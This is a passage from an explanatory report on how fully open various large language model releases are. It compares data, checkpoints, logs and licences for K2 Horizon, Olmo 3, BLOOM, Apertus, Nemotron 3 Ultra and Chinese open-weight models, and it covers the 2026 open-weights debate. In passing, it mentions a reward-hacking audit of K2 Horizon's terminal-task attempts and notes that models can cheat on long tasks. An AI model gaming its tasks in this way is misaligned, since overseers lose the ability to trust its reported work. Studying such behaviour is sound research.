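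| Pre-training data | The 5.93-trillion-token mix and the 9-trillion-token pool behind it | Full |
| Mid- and post-training data | Datasets for every stage | Full |
| Code | Data processing, training and evaluation | Full |
| Checkpoints | Copies from within each stage, and the final model of each | Full |
| Logs | Public records for the Base, Think and Instruct runs | Full |
| Evaluations | Scores, test software and the program used to remove benchmark questions | Full |

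K2 Horizon's flagship has the same scores as Olmo 3 except for two partial scores on data. Olmo 3's full score for pre-training data needs a qualification, because Ai2 reconstructed the mix after training and included a whole document if the model had read even one token of it. A document missing from the files was therefore not in the training data, but the files may contain passages that the model never read.

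### How OLMoTrace works

In April 2025 Ai2 launched OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights phrases in a model's answer and shows where the same words occur in its training data. It searches the pre-training, mid-training and post-training text, so it requires access to all three.

Suppose a model answers, "The old mill at Harrow Ford was built in 1741 by two brothers." (The place and the numbers below are invented.)

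Ai2 converts the training data to tokens in advance and builds a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. Looking up a phrase then works like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so searching four trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons.

For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the data. It then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. For example, if "was built in 1741 by" is a match, the tool drops "built in 1741 by".

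Most matches are trivial, since nearly any four common words have appeared together somewhere. The tool therefore estimates how unusual each phrase is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)$$

If "1741" accounts for one token in two million, the phrase "was built in 1741 by" might score 10<sup>−16</sup>, while "The old mill at" might score 2.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. A lower score means a rarer phrase. The tool keeps roughly one phrase for every 20 tokens of the answer, so it would keep only the phrase with the date.

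It then fetches up to ten documents that contain the phrase and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the whole answer. A parish history that mentions Harrow Ford would rank above a page about a bridge that "was built in 1741 by" a duke. The user sees the highlighted phrase with the documents beside it.

The parish history may confirm the date, but the match doesn't prove the model got the date there. The model could have learned it from a page with different wording, such as "dating from 1741", which an exact search can't find. Many documents may contain the same phrase, and the tool doesn't measure how much each one affected the weights. The model may also have guessed the year and put it in a common sentence pattern, in which case the page about the duke's bridge would match just as well. Ai2's launch post goes too far when it says people can trace behaviours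 to the data and decisions "that produced them".

Researchers could test whether the suspected documents caused the answer by retraining the model without them and checking whether the answer changes. The published data makes this possible, and Ai2's small models make it practical. Pre-training the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one eight-GPU server, although a model that small may never learn the fact in question.

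### Google's repeat of the 7B run

The most thorough outside use of Olmo 3 so far is a retraining of the 7B model, described in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran et al., 2026). The team wanted to test Google's training software on Google's TPU chips and needed a large run by someone else to compare against. They started from Ai2's untrained initial weights, trained on the released data mix for 1.41 million steps (about 5.93 trillion tokens), and then repeated the mid-training stage.

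The loss followed Ai2's published curve to the end, and the two models also matched on text held out of training. The engineers had simplified the learning-rate schedule and used the reconstructed data mix, so the result didn't depend on copying every detail. They began a second run from their own random weights to see whether the result depended on Ai2's starting weights. Its loss stayed close to the curve for 50,000 steps, about 3.5% of the full training run.

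At one stage Google's model seemed to be beating the original. Tests on held-out text showed that it had instead memorised training data because of a fault in the program that fed it data. The engineers could compare their results with the published log, but if they had relied on that alone, they would have mistaken the lower training loss for success.

After a machine failed during mid-training, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint and retrained 127 steps, and the logged loss matched the first pass at every step. The training of K2 Horizon's flagship did not reproduce exactly when IFM repeatedly restarted it from one checkpoint, so reproducibility seems to depend on the software and hardware as well as on the size of the run.

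Google's reproduction is incomplete because the engineers haven't run the long-document stage or post-training. It also isn't fully independent, since Ai2's team shares the byline. Even so, it goes further than any outside work on K2 Horizon.

Other groups have used only part of the record. The study of individual neurons described earlier, for example, used checkpoints from OLMoE, Ai2's mixture-of-experts model. Ai2 also says its open releases have helped independent researchers find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and reused human writing in language models.

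### A complete 32B or a larger, less complete 375B

Olmo 3 is the better choice for studying what a model learned from its training data. A researcher can count how often a fact appears in that data, find when the model began to output it correctly, and check whether post-training examples repeated it. With K2 Horizon's flagship, the count may be too low because some of the training text is missing.

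The 32B Olmo model also needs less hardware than IFM's flagship. Its weights take up about 64 GB, so they fit on one H200, while IFM splits its flagship across eight GPUs. Even 32B is too large for most universities to train from scratch for experiments. At the speed Ai2 measured, pre-training Olmo 3 7B would take about 214,000 H100 hours, or roughly $430,000 at $2 an hour. The Olmicro models cover sizes below 7B, with 1,707 checkpoints across the five sizes.

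It is hard to know whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Ai2 fitted a trend to the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the average score of the 2.7B model to within 0.3 points. That is encouraging, and Ai2 tested the prediction by training the larger model, which IFM did not do for its data mix forecast. But the 2.7B model is only about twice the size of the next largest, and an average can hide abilities that appear suddenly.

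Some things can be studied only in a model like the flagship. Olmo 3 is dense, so researchers can't use it to study how a router divides work among 192 experts. It accepts inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens, compared with 524,288 for K2 Horizon. A model also has to be capable of long tasks before anyone can study how it cheats on them. The reward-hacking audit of K2 Horizon relied on hundreds of successful attempts at terminal tasks, whereas the main results for Olmo 3.1 Think include no test of long agentic work. K2 Horizon is the more capable agent, so its record may be more useful than Ai2's for studying agent safety, even though only Ai2's is complete.

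Researchers could develop an explanation on Olmo, where every document is available, and then look for the same pattern in K2 Horizon's checkpoints. A match would show that the pattern holds despite a tenfold increase in size and a change of design, even if the missing data left its cause uncertain.

### Can Ai2 go larger?

Ai2 is training its next Olmo, a mixture of experts that also uses recurrent layers. As of October, it had not announced the model's size. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, says Ai2 designed its new training software to handle such models into the trillion-parameter range, though the next Olmo may be smaller.

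Some of the people who built Olmo 3 have left Ai2. Chief executive Ali Farhadi left in March 2026, and board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire, a technology news site, that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi and OLMo co-lead Hannaneh Hajishirzi both went to Microsoft. At least ten former Ai2 staff had made the same move by about May, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. They include six of the 30 core contributors listed in the Olmo 3 paper.

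Ai2's funding is also uncertain. Its main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions. Unnamed people quoted in GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* said the fund was replacing its yearly grant with funding for separate proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said Ai2's work and mission "remain the same". Ai2 also has a five-year, $152 million project with the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA to build open models for science. The project brought a new computing cluster online in the spring.

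The computing time for a final training run probably isn't what limits Ai2. Training Olmo 3 32B took 1,024 H100s for 56 days, or nearly 1.4 million GPU-hours, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. The earlier estimate for K2 Horizon's flagship is only about a quarter higher, though a real run would probably take longer. Ai2's main pre-training run took about 25% more GPU time than its measured speed implies, partly because of crashes. The $2.75 million also excludes salaries and the research before the final run. Still, Ai2's 2025 computing budget could cover a model of K2 Horizon's size, if Ai2 can keep enough people who know how to train one.

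## BLOOM, Apertus and Nemotron 3 Ultra: is K2 Horizon the largest?

K2 Horizon's flagship has 379 billion parameters. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released three months earlier, has 561 billion, so MBZUAI's claim to have the largest fully open model depends on whether Nemotron counts as fully open. NVIDIA released the weights, code, a technical report and much of the training data, but not training logs or checkpoints from throughout the run. Nemotron therefore qualifies unless a fully open release must include those logs and checkpoints.

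BLOOM held a similar record before K2 Horizon, and Apertus, an older Swiss model, took more computation to train than K2 Horizon's flagship did.

### BLOOM, the earlier record holder

BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters, came out in July 2022. According to *BLOOM* (2022), hundreds of researchers in BigScience, an international collaboration, built the model and trained it for three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government.

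BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, holds about 1.6 TB of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience let people download only part of it, and only after they accepted the project's ethical charter. BigScience researchers later built a tool that searched the whole corpus and showed a short passage around each match. A novelist could use it to look for their own book without BigScience giving anyone a copy. A similar tool would suit the text that IFM can't redistribute.

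BLOOM's licence is its other weak point. Anyone may download and change the model, but the licence forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice or predicting for the police whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same limits. The Open Source Initiative's reviewers thought BLOOM would probably meet their Definition if its legal terms were different.

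LLM360 credited BLOOM in its 2023 comparison table with disclosing every item listed, so by that standard BLOOM was the largest fully open model of its time. Part of BLOOM's corpus was never available for download, but the same is true of K2 Horizon's. Anyone who still counts K2 Horizon as fully open can therefore exclude BLOOM only because of its licence.

LLM-jp-3 172B also rivaled BLOOM before K2 Horizon. Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained it on about 2.1 trillion tokens, released it in December 2024, and called it the world's largest model with everything open, including the training data. MBZUAI made much the same claim for K2 Horizon.

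### Apertus and the websites that opted out

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. It released the weights under Apache 2.0, along with checkpoints, training code, evaluation software and data preparation scripts.

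Apertus has too few total parameters to be the largest, but its team took unusual care over whose text it used. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. Many publishers began to block AI crawlers only after ChatGPT appeared, when Common Crawl had already been copying their sites for a decade. The Apertus team applied the robots.txt files from January 2025 to the older copies too. If a newspaper had blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team removed its articles from the 2015 snapshots.

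The team lost about 8% of its English tokens and 4% of the rest this way. In tests with 1.5-billion-parameter models, Swiss researchers found that removing such sites barely affected general knowledge but reduced knowledge of specialised fields like biomedicine, where a few large publishers own much of the text.

The team also changed the loss so that the model would be less likely to recite its training text. The method, called the goldfish loss, leaves some tokens out:

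$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t G_t}\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\,\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The method skips about one token in 50, setting *G<sub>t</sub>* to 0 for those tokens and 1 for the others. The preceding tokens determine whether it skips a token, so if a passage appears on a hundred websites, it skips the same words in every copy. The model still uses those words as context for what follows, but it is never trained to predict them, so it tends to make mistakes there when it tries to recite the passage.

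Honouring later opt-outs is difficult once the data has been published. If thousands of people have downloaded a fixed copy, a site owner who later opts out can't remove the pages from those copies. A developer who publishes scripts instead can apply new opt-outs each time someone rebuilds the dataset, but the rebuilt text then differs from the text the model was trained on. Apertus gets only a partial score for its data on the checklist, but a publisher who wants to opt out might prefer its approach.

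### How much of Nemotron's data NVIDIA has published

Nemotron 3 Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model, like K2 Horizon's flagship. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's reference page on the Nemotron family, *LLM Info* (2026), gives the exact total as 560.5 billion parameters. IFM listed the rounded figures in its launch-day comparison table, so readers could see then that a larger model with published data existed.

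NVIDIA has described the data release in several ways. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which introduced the model family, the company promised to release "all data for which we hold redistribution rights". The abstract of the technical report on Ultra refers only to "the training data". On the model card, NVIDIA (2026) writes in one place that it has released "major portions" of the pre-training corpus and in another that it releases the final data.

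"Major portions" is the accurate description. The card puts the training data at 14.8 trillion tokens in 226 datasets, and the published pre-training collections come to about 12 trillion:

| Collection | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC v2 and v2.1 | 9.1 trillion | English web pages, with model-written rephrasings and translations |
| Pretraining-Code v1, v2 and v3 | 1.7 trillion | Locations of source files on GitHub, and synthetic code |
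| Specialized and SFT-style sets | 660 billion | Synthetic questions, answers and exercises |
| Nemotron-CC-Code | 428 billion | Code taken from web pages |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 133 billion | Mathematics taken from web pages |
| Pretraining-Legal | 4 billion | Regulations, court opinions and questions about them |

That would be 81% of the total, but some of it consists of pointers to text rather than the text itself. For at least 920 billion tokens of source code, NVIDIA publishes only each file's GitHub project name, path and version. Anyone who wants the code has to download it, and some will no longer be available. Without these pointers, the share falls to about 75%, or about 71% if all the human-written code in the collections is published this way. Both figures are rough because the 14.8 trillion may include post-training data.

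Most of the data NVIDIA withholds belongs to someone else or came from a vendor. The card lists a commercial collection of translations from TAUS, coding problems from HackerRank, a mathematics dataset from Turing and terminal tasks from Mercor. NVIDIA also keeps several of its own reinforcement-learning datasets private. It doesn't give the size of dozens of synthetic datasets or name the model that generated some of them.

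NVIDIA has released much more than IFM from the later stages of training. It has published around 50 post-training datasets under CC BY 4.0, the same licence IFM uses for its web text, plus 55 environments for reinforcement learning. IFM lists no dataset for mid- or post-training. Both releases get a partial score in that row of the checklist, which overstates K2 Horizon's openness. Nemotron is the better starting point for anyone who wants to read the examples that taught a large model to use tools.

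The list of datasets is useful even where the data is missing, because it can reveal questions that nobody would have known to ask from the weights alone. One entry, for a post-training set about choosing between software patches, names SWE-bench Verified as a source. On the same card, NVIDIA reports that the model solves 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. The entry doesn't prove that Nemotron trained on the answers, because NVIDIA doesn't explain which part of the benchmark it used or how. NVIDIA should clarify whether it did.

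### Data that outsiders may train on but not study

The terms of use are a bigger obstacle than the missing text. At least 93% of the 12 trillion tokens are in collections that NVIDIA makes available only through an approval form. Applicants must accept the NVIDIA Data Agreement for Model Training, under which NVIDIA (2025) provides the data "solely for the purpose of internal training" of the applicant's own AI models.

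The agreement rules out most of the reasons for wanting open data. A newspaper searching Nemotron-CC for its own articles, or a researcher checking it for benchmark questions, would be using it for something other than training. Recipients may not pass on any of the data or publish test results about the datasets without NVIDIA's written consent, although they can publish results for models they train. NVIDIA can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the recipient then has two weeks to delete the data.

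Approval isn't automatic either. Crepaldi wrote on Hugging Face, in *Request for access to Nemotron datasets*, that NVIDIA had declined applications for two of the datasets, and asked why. One refusal is little evidence of how many people NVIDIA turns away, but nobody needs permission to download IFM's collections.

NVIDIA gives copyright as the reason. *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release* explains that copyright covers how a text is written but not the facts in it, and that the agreement limits people to uses that US law protects as fair, such as training. This position is coherent, since NVIDIA doesn't own the web pages it is distributing. IFM took a riskier approach that is far more useful to researchers. It doesn't own its web pages either, but it released them under CC BY 4.0 and left users to deal with the authors' rights.

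On its reference page, NVIDIA describes the pre-training collections as "revocable, non-transferable, training-only licences" and advises people to say "open weights" or "open model" instead of "open source". Yet on the same page it quotes its own product site, which calls the models "truly open source".

### The missing checkpoints and logs

NVIDIA released four versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the base model, the finished model, a compressed copy and a version that scores answers for reinforcement learning. It saved many more during training. The technical report describes averaging checkpoints saved every 25 billion tokens, or about 800 checkpoints over 20 trillion tokens.

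Those checkpoints would be valuable because NVIDIA did most of the run's arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, where other developers typically use 16 or 8 bits, and because the training loss began to diverge at one point. To measure the effect of the low precision, the engineers continued training from the checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens in 16-bit arithmetic, for 74 billion tokens each. The loss improved by less than 0.4% on average and the divergence still happened, so the 4-bit format probably didn't cause it.

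Outsiders can't verify NVIDIA's account of this, because the company didn't release the three checkpoints and published the loss only as charts. K2 Horizon's public logs and checkpoints would let outsiders investigate such a problem themselves.

The table scores the four releases on the same checklist:

| Component | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | Nemotron 3 Ultra | K2 Horizon 375B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
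| Weights | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Licence | Partial | Full | Full | Full |
| Pre-training data | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Mid- and post-training data | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Code | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Checkpoints | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
| Logs | Full | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Evaluations | Full | Full | Full | Full |

BLOOM gets full marks for later-stage data because it had no mid-training and BigScience published the tasks it used for fine-tuning. Nemotron's licence, OpenMDW 1.1, is a permissive Linux Foundation licence that allows commercial use. The Open Source Initiative hasn't approved it, which matters under the Initiative's own Definition but not on this checklist.

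### Would the same standard fail K2 Horizon?

The data restrictions that count against Nemotron may also affect K2 Horizon. About 7.5 trillion tokens of the text that IFM prepared for K2 Horizon came from NVIDIA, mostly from two versions of Nemotron-CC. If those are v2 and v2.1, which require an approval form, anyone rebuilding K2 Horizon's corpus must apply to NVIDIA and accept the same terms. NVIDIA could also withdraw the data later.

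In that case IFM had to withhold the text, because the agreement forbids passing it on. But the agreement leaves the rights to trained models with the people who train them, so it wouldn't stop IFM from releasing K2 Horizon under Apache 2.0.

Judging each developer only on the data it made or collected itself would help MBZUAI's claim, but the result would be perverse. K2 Horizon would do well, apart from its multilingual text and the later stages, and Nemotron would fail. The same web pages would count against NVIDIA, which gives approved applicants access to them, but not against IFM, which doesn't supply them at all.

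NVIDIA has also published a larger share of its data than IFM. IFM's five collections hold very roughly 12.5 trillion tokens, a little under half of the 26 trillion or so it had prepared, while NVIDIA has published over 70% of its corpus as text. IFM's data comes with far better terms, though, so which of the two is more open on data depends on the intended use. A company training its own model may get more from NVIDIA, while an auditor will get more from IFM.

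K2 Horizon and Nemotron 3 Ultra differ more clearly in their published training records. The K2 Team says its release follows LLM360's definition of open source, which has required intermediate checkpoints and logs since 2023. K2 Horizon's release includes both, while Nemotron's includes neither in full. LLM360 set this requirement long before Nemotron 3 existed, so IFM could not have invented it to exclude that model.

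K2 Horizon would immediately lose its claim to be the largest fully open model, though, if NVIDIA uploaded a few dozen of its saved checkpoints and its logs. Each checkpoint would take up about 1.1 TB at 16 bits per parameter, a trivial amount of storage for NVIDIA.

### Largest by which measure?

Even with Nemotron excluded, "largest" is ambiguous. The compute figures below use the same rule of thumb as before, and the K2 Horizon figure includes mid-training.

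| Measure | K2 Horizon 375B | Nemotron 3 Ultra | BLOOM | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 379 billion | 561 billion | 176 billion | 70 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 24 billion | 55 billion | 176 billion | 70 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 15.1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.37 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
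| Training text published by the developer | About 12.5 trillion tokens | 10.5 to 11.1 trillion tokens, mostly restricted | Part of a 1.6 TB corpus | Mainly scripts for rebuilding it |

The flagship far exceeds both BLOOM and Apertus on only one measure of the model itself, total parameters. BLOOM uses over seven times as many parameters on each token. Apertus took more than twice the compute to train, and so did K2-V2, IFM's previous model. K2 Horizon's smaller models compare better on the amount of training text, since four of them were trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, more than Nemotron.

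K2 Horizon probably leads in the amount of text its developer has published, but the estimate for IFM's web collection is too rough to be sure. It leads comfortably if only text free of NVIDIA's conditions is counted.

MBZUAI also called K2 Horizon the largest fully open "model release", which might mean all six models together. The six have 467 billion parameters combined, fewer than Nemotron 3 Ultra alone.

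Taking total parameters as the measure, the claim comes out differently under each meaning of "fully open":

| What the release must include | K2 Horizon | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Is K2 Horizon the largest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, code, methodology and much of the training data | Passes | Passes | No, Nemotron is |
| The same, plus logs and checkpoints from throughout training | Passes | Fails | Yes, among these models |
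| Everything in the Open Source Initiative's Definition | Uncertain, because IFM describes some data only vaguely | Fails on its licence | Only if IFM's descriptions are good enough |
| All the training text | Fails | Fails | No |

The first row is closest to what MBZUAI told the public. Its announcement defined "fully open" as weights, code, training data and methodology, and didn't mention logs or checkpoints. If other models get the same allowance for missing data that K2 Horizon needs, the headline was wrong under that definition on the day it appeared. IFM hadn't yet released the flagship's intermediate checkpoints, data or training code, so the headline wasn't true by the second row's standard either.

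The claim became defensible in November, when IFM published the inventory. A careful version of the claim is that K2 Horizon's flagship is the largest model, by total parameters, with public training logs, checkpoints from every stage and a large part of its pre-training text. Nemotron 3 Ultra is larger and comes with much of its training data, but it lacks the full logs and checkpoints. Other larger open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, come without their training data. NVIDIA's other recent models don't affect the claim. Nemotron 3 Super, at 124 billion parameters, is much smaller than K2 Horizon's flagship, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers later models in the tiers below Ultra.

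In its strictest sense, "fully open" requires every training text to be public, and K2 Horizon doesn't qualify. The largest model that does is probably LLM-jp-3 172B, if the Japanese institute's description of its release is right. Otherwise, it may be K2-V2, with 70 billion parameters.

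## Chinese open-weight models and Eric Xing's contrast

When IFM released K2 Horizon, Reuters contrasted it with the open-weight models of "some Chinese developers", which people can download without learning much about how they were built. Reuters made this comparison itself, and Eric Xing didn't mention China in any of the launch remarks that Reuters, The National, tbreak and MBZUAI quoted. He had talked about Chinese models in January, and MBZUAI had criticised them more harshly a month earlier. MBZUAI's criticism is right about data and mostly wrong about methods, and its point about data applies equally to most American and European open-weight models.

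### What Xing said about Chinese models

In the Reuters story of 3 September 2026, which The Express Tribune carried, Xing called K2 Horizon "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like". He also wanted it to convince regulators and others who shape policy that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive". tbreak quoted him saying that "open source is much more than open weights", again without naming a country or company. His remarks to The National, reported by Combs, were about closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

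Xing commented on Chinese releases in late January 2026, when IFM released K2 Think V2. In the Financial Times' *UAE launches ‘sovereign’ open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*, he said that the "western community" had not yet answered the Chinese open-weight models and that MBZUAI was "filling that void". He also saw "a non-trivial risk factor" in using even open-weight models if "you don't know how they were produced". That warning applies to any model whose production is undisclosed, wherever it comes from. It now applies in part to K2 Horizon, because Chinese open-weight models generated some of its training data.

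MBZUAI had gone further in a December 2025 post titled *K2-V2*, writing that Chinese open-weight models "reveal almost nothing about how they were built" and that developers don't know "what data, methods, or optimizations went into these models". IFM has since been more careful. In its November 2026 technical report, the K2 Team writes that the "data, intermediate states, and decisions" behind open-weight models are rarely released, without singling out China.

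### The argument over open weights in summer 2026

In its launch announcement, MBZUAI said K2 Horizon went "well beyond the 'open weights' dialogue" of recent weeks. That debate was mostly about whether governments should restrict downloadable models, and much less about training data.

Moonshot AI set off the argument on 17 July by unveiling Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than seven times as many as K2 Horizon's flagship. Krywko's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Chinese open-weight models already held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

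The Trump administration considered extending its scrutiny of powerful American models to Chinese open ones. According to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies responded with an open letter against "premature restrictions". Prior (2026), in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*, counted 25 signatories. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview quoted in ITPro's *These Chinese models are excellent* that excellent open models "should be used". Nvidia gains from the spread of these models because it sells the chips that people run them on.

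On the other side, Krywko quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which competes with open-weight models. Ball argued that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism". There is better evidence for the security worry. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Hedlin proposes that the United States develop safer open-weight models itself.

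The Chinese government has its own reservations. Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in a July speech, but Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi's next point was about security and control. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

By mid-October the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that includes procurement bans and support for American alternatives.

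Publishing training data does little to address worries about cyberattacks, since IFM can't recall K2 Horizon's weights any more than Moonshot can recall Kimi K3's. It is more relevant to Xing's concern about whether to trust a model with an unknown history.

### What DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu publish

Moonshot published K3's weights and a technical report on 27 July. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua, says the release also included the key infrastructure behind the model's training, but does not mention training data.

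Alibaba's Qwen3.8 comes in several sizes. The 27-billion-parameter model beat K2 Horizon's flagship on most shared measures. Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter version in July and promised to release the weights soon. V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) are open-weight too.

The table scores these four releases together because they differ little on the checklist. It also includes GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model that generated much of K2 Horizon's training text.

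| Component | The four Chinese releases | GPT-OSS-120B | K2 Horizon 375B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | At least partial | Partial | Full |
| Pre-training data | None | None | Partial |
| Mid- and post-training data | None | None | Partial |
| Code | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Checkpoints | None | None | Full |
| Logs | At most partial | None | Full |
| Evaluations | Partial | Partial | Full |

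A full score for weights requires releasing both the base model and the finished one, and OpenAI released only the finished version of GPT-OSS. A loss chart in a technical report is enough for a partial score on logs.

The table leaves out licences because a single developer may release its models under different terms. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under a licence that banned certain uses, then released R1 a month later under the permissive MIT licence. Alibaba attached conditions to Qwen2.5-72B but used Apache 2.0 for most of the smaller models in that series. GLM-5.3 has its developer's own licence, which Cornelißen contrasts with K2 Horizon's Apache 2.0. In its launch statement, Moonshot allows people to run and adapt K3 for "internal research or end-user product creation". That wording doesn't clearly cover selling access to K3 itself, so a company that wants to do so would need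 to read the licence closely.

### Do they withhold their methods?

The checklist has no row for a written account of methods, the part of the record that Chinese developers share most freely. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" gives the model's dimensions, the learning-rate and batch-size schedules, the number of training tokens (14.8 trillion) and the GPU time for the full training run (about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800s). DeepSeek disclosed more about GPU time than IFM has, since the K2 Team doesn't say how many GPU-hours it used to pre-train K2 Horizon.

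Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that the most popular papers on its site come largely from the Chinese developers ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team.

IFM is one of the beneficiaries, because it could copy a proven model shape instead of searching for one. The K2 Team says it took the number of layers, their width and the arrangement of attention heads in its 3.7B, 7B and 32B models from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The 32B, for example, has 64 layers, each 5,120 numbers wide, with 64 attention heads.

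The two mixture-of-experts models follow DeepSeekMoE, a design that DeepSeek published in 2024. Suppose a layer has 24 large experts and the router picks one for each token. DeepSeek's idea was to split the experts into smaller ones and pick more of them. Splitting each of the 24 into eight gives 192 small experts, and using eight of them takes about the same computation as using one large expert. But the number of possible combinations rises from 24 to

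$$\binom{192}{8} \approx 4 \times 10^{13}$$

so the model can match its experts to each token much more closely. DeepSeekMoE also has shared experts that process every token, which spares the others from each learning the same common patterns. K2 Horizon's flagship uses the same numbers of small experts as this example, plus one shared expert.

Other parts of K2 Horizon have Chinese precedents. The K2 Team first planned a batch size of about 67 million tokens for the flagship, close to the roughly 63 million DeepSeek reported for V3, but halved it after running tests. The formula for comparing each reinforcement-learning attempt with the rest of its group appeared in DeepSeek's 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*.

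MBZUAI's claim that Chinese models "reveal almost nothing about how they were built" is wrong as a general statement, because IFM could not have borrowed these designs if it were true.

It is fair to make the narrower complaint that developers choose what goes into a technical report and readers usually can't check it. DeepSeek wrote that it never had to roll back V3's training run. The K2 Team reported 40 rollbacks for its flagship, and outsiders can look for them in the public logs. DeepSeek may have had a smoother run, but nobody outside the company can confirm that without its logs.

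Reports also tend to be vaguest about data. A developer may describe its filters and broad categories of data without naming the websites it used or publishing the prompts it gave to a teacher model. The K2 Team calls the pipelines that build training data the part of development "that open releases most rarely disclose". This criticism is fairer than MBZUAI's, and IFM is in a good position to make it because it has released its own pipelines.

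### American and European models with secret data

Developers of open-weight models usually keep their data secret, whatever country they are in. GPT-OSS scores no better than the Chinese releases in the table. The four models that failed the volunteers' tests against the Open Source Initiative's Definition (Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral) all came from American or French companies.

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), told the institute that open weights let people run a model but not learn whether to trust it or how to improve it, and that "American labs and Chinese labs alike" are nowhere close to letting people learn those things.

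The US government hasn't made releasing training data a prominent requirement either. *U.S. Department of Energy Launches the Genesis Open Models Initiative* (2026) announces a programme to build "transparent" models for scientific research and describes them as open-weight.

The exceptions also come from several countries. Ai2 and, to a lesser extent, NVIDIA in the United States publish training data, as do the Apertus team in Switzerland and LLM-jp in Japan. Xing's worry about models of unknown origin is an equally good reason to prefer any of their models to DeepSeek's or to GPT-OSS.

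### The case that weights are enough

On the day IFM released K2 Horizon, the Saudi company Humain announced a 428-billion-parameter Arabic model built on MiniMax-M3, a Chinese open-weight model. Humain trained MiniMax-M3 further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text instead of training a model from scratch, according to *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026). By the usual rule of thumb, training that model on a trillion tokens takes about 6% of the computation that IFM used for its flagship.

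This is strong but not conclusive evidence that weights are enough for adaptation. Liu quotes an expert who calls the project a collaboration, so MiniMax may have given Humain help it doesn't offer the public.

The investor Tunguz notes that Cursor, which makes programming software, built a product on Kimi K2.5. IFM built the first K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. By March 2026 users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Xinhua cites.

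Downloaded weights also give an organisation privacy and control. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) points out that people who use a closed model send their data to the company that runs it. A hospital could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, keep patient records there, and use the same version indefinitely. With a closed model, the provider decides retention policies and the timing of changes, among other things, according to the market researcher IDC (2026).

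Price matters too. Moonshot charged a third as much for Kimi K3 as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, and other companies can host Kimi K3 in competition with Moonshot. Axios argues that most corporate AI work, such as summarising documents or routine coding, doesn't need the smartest model.

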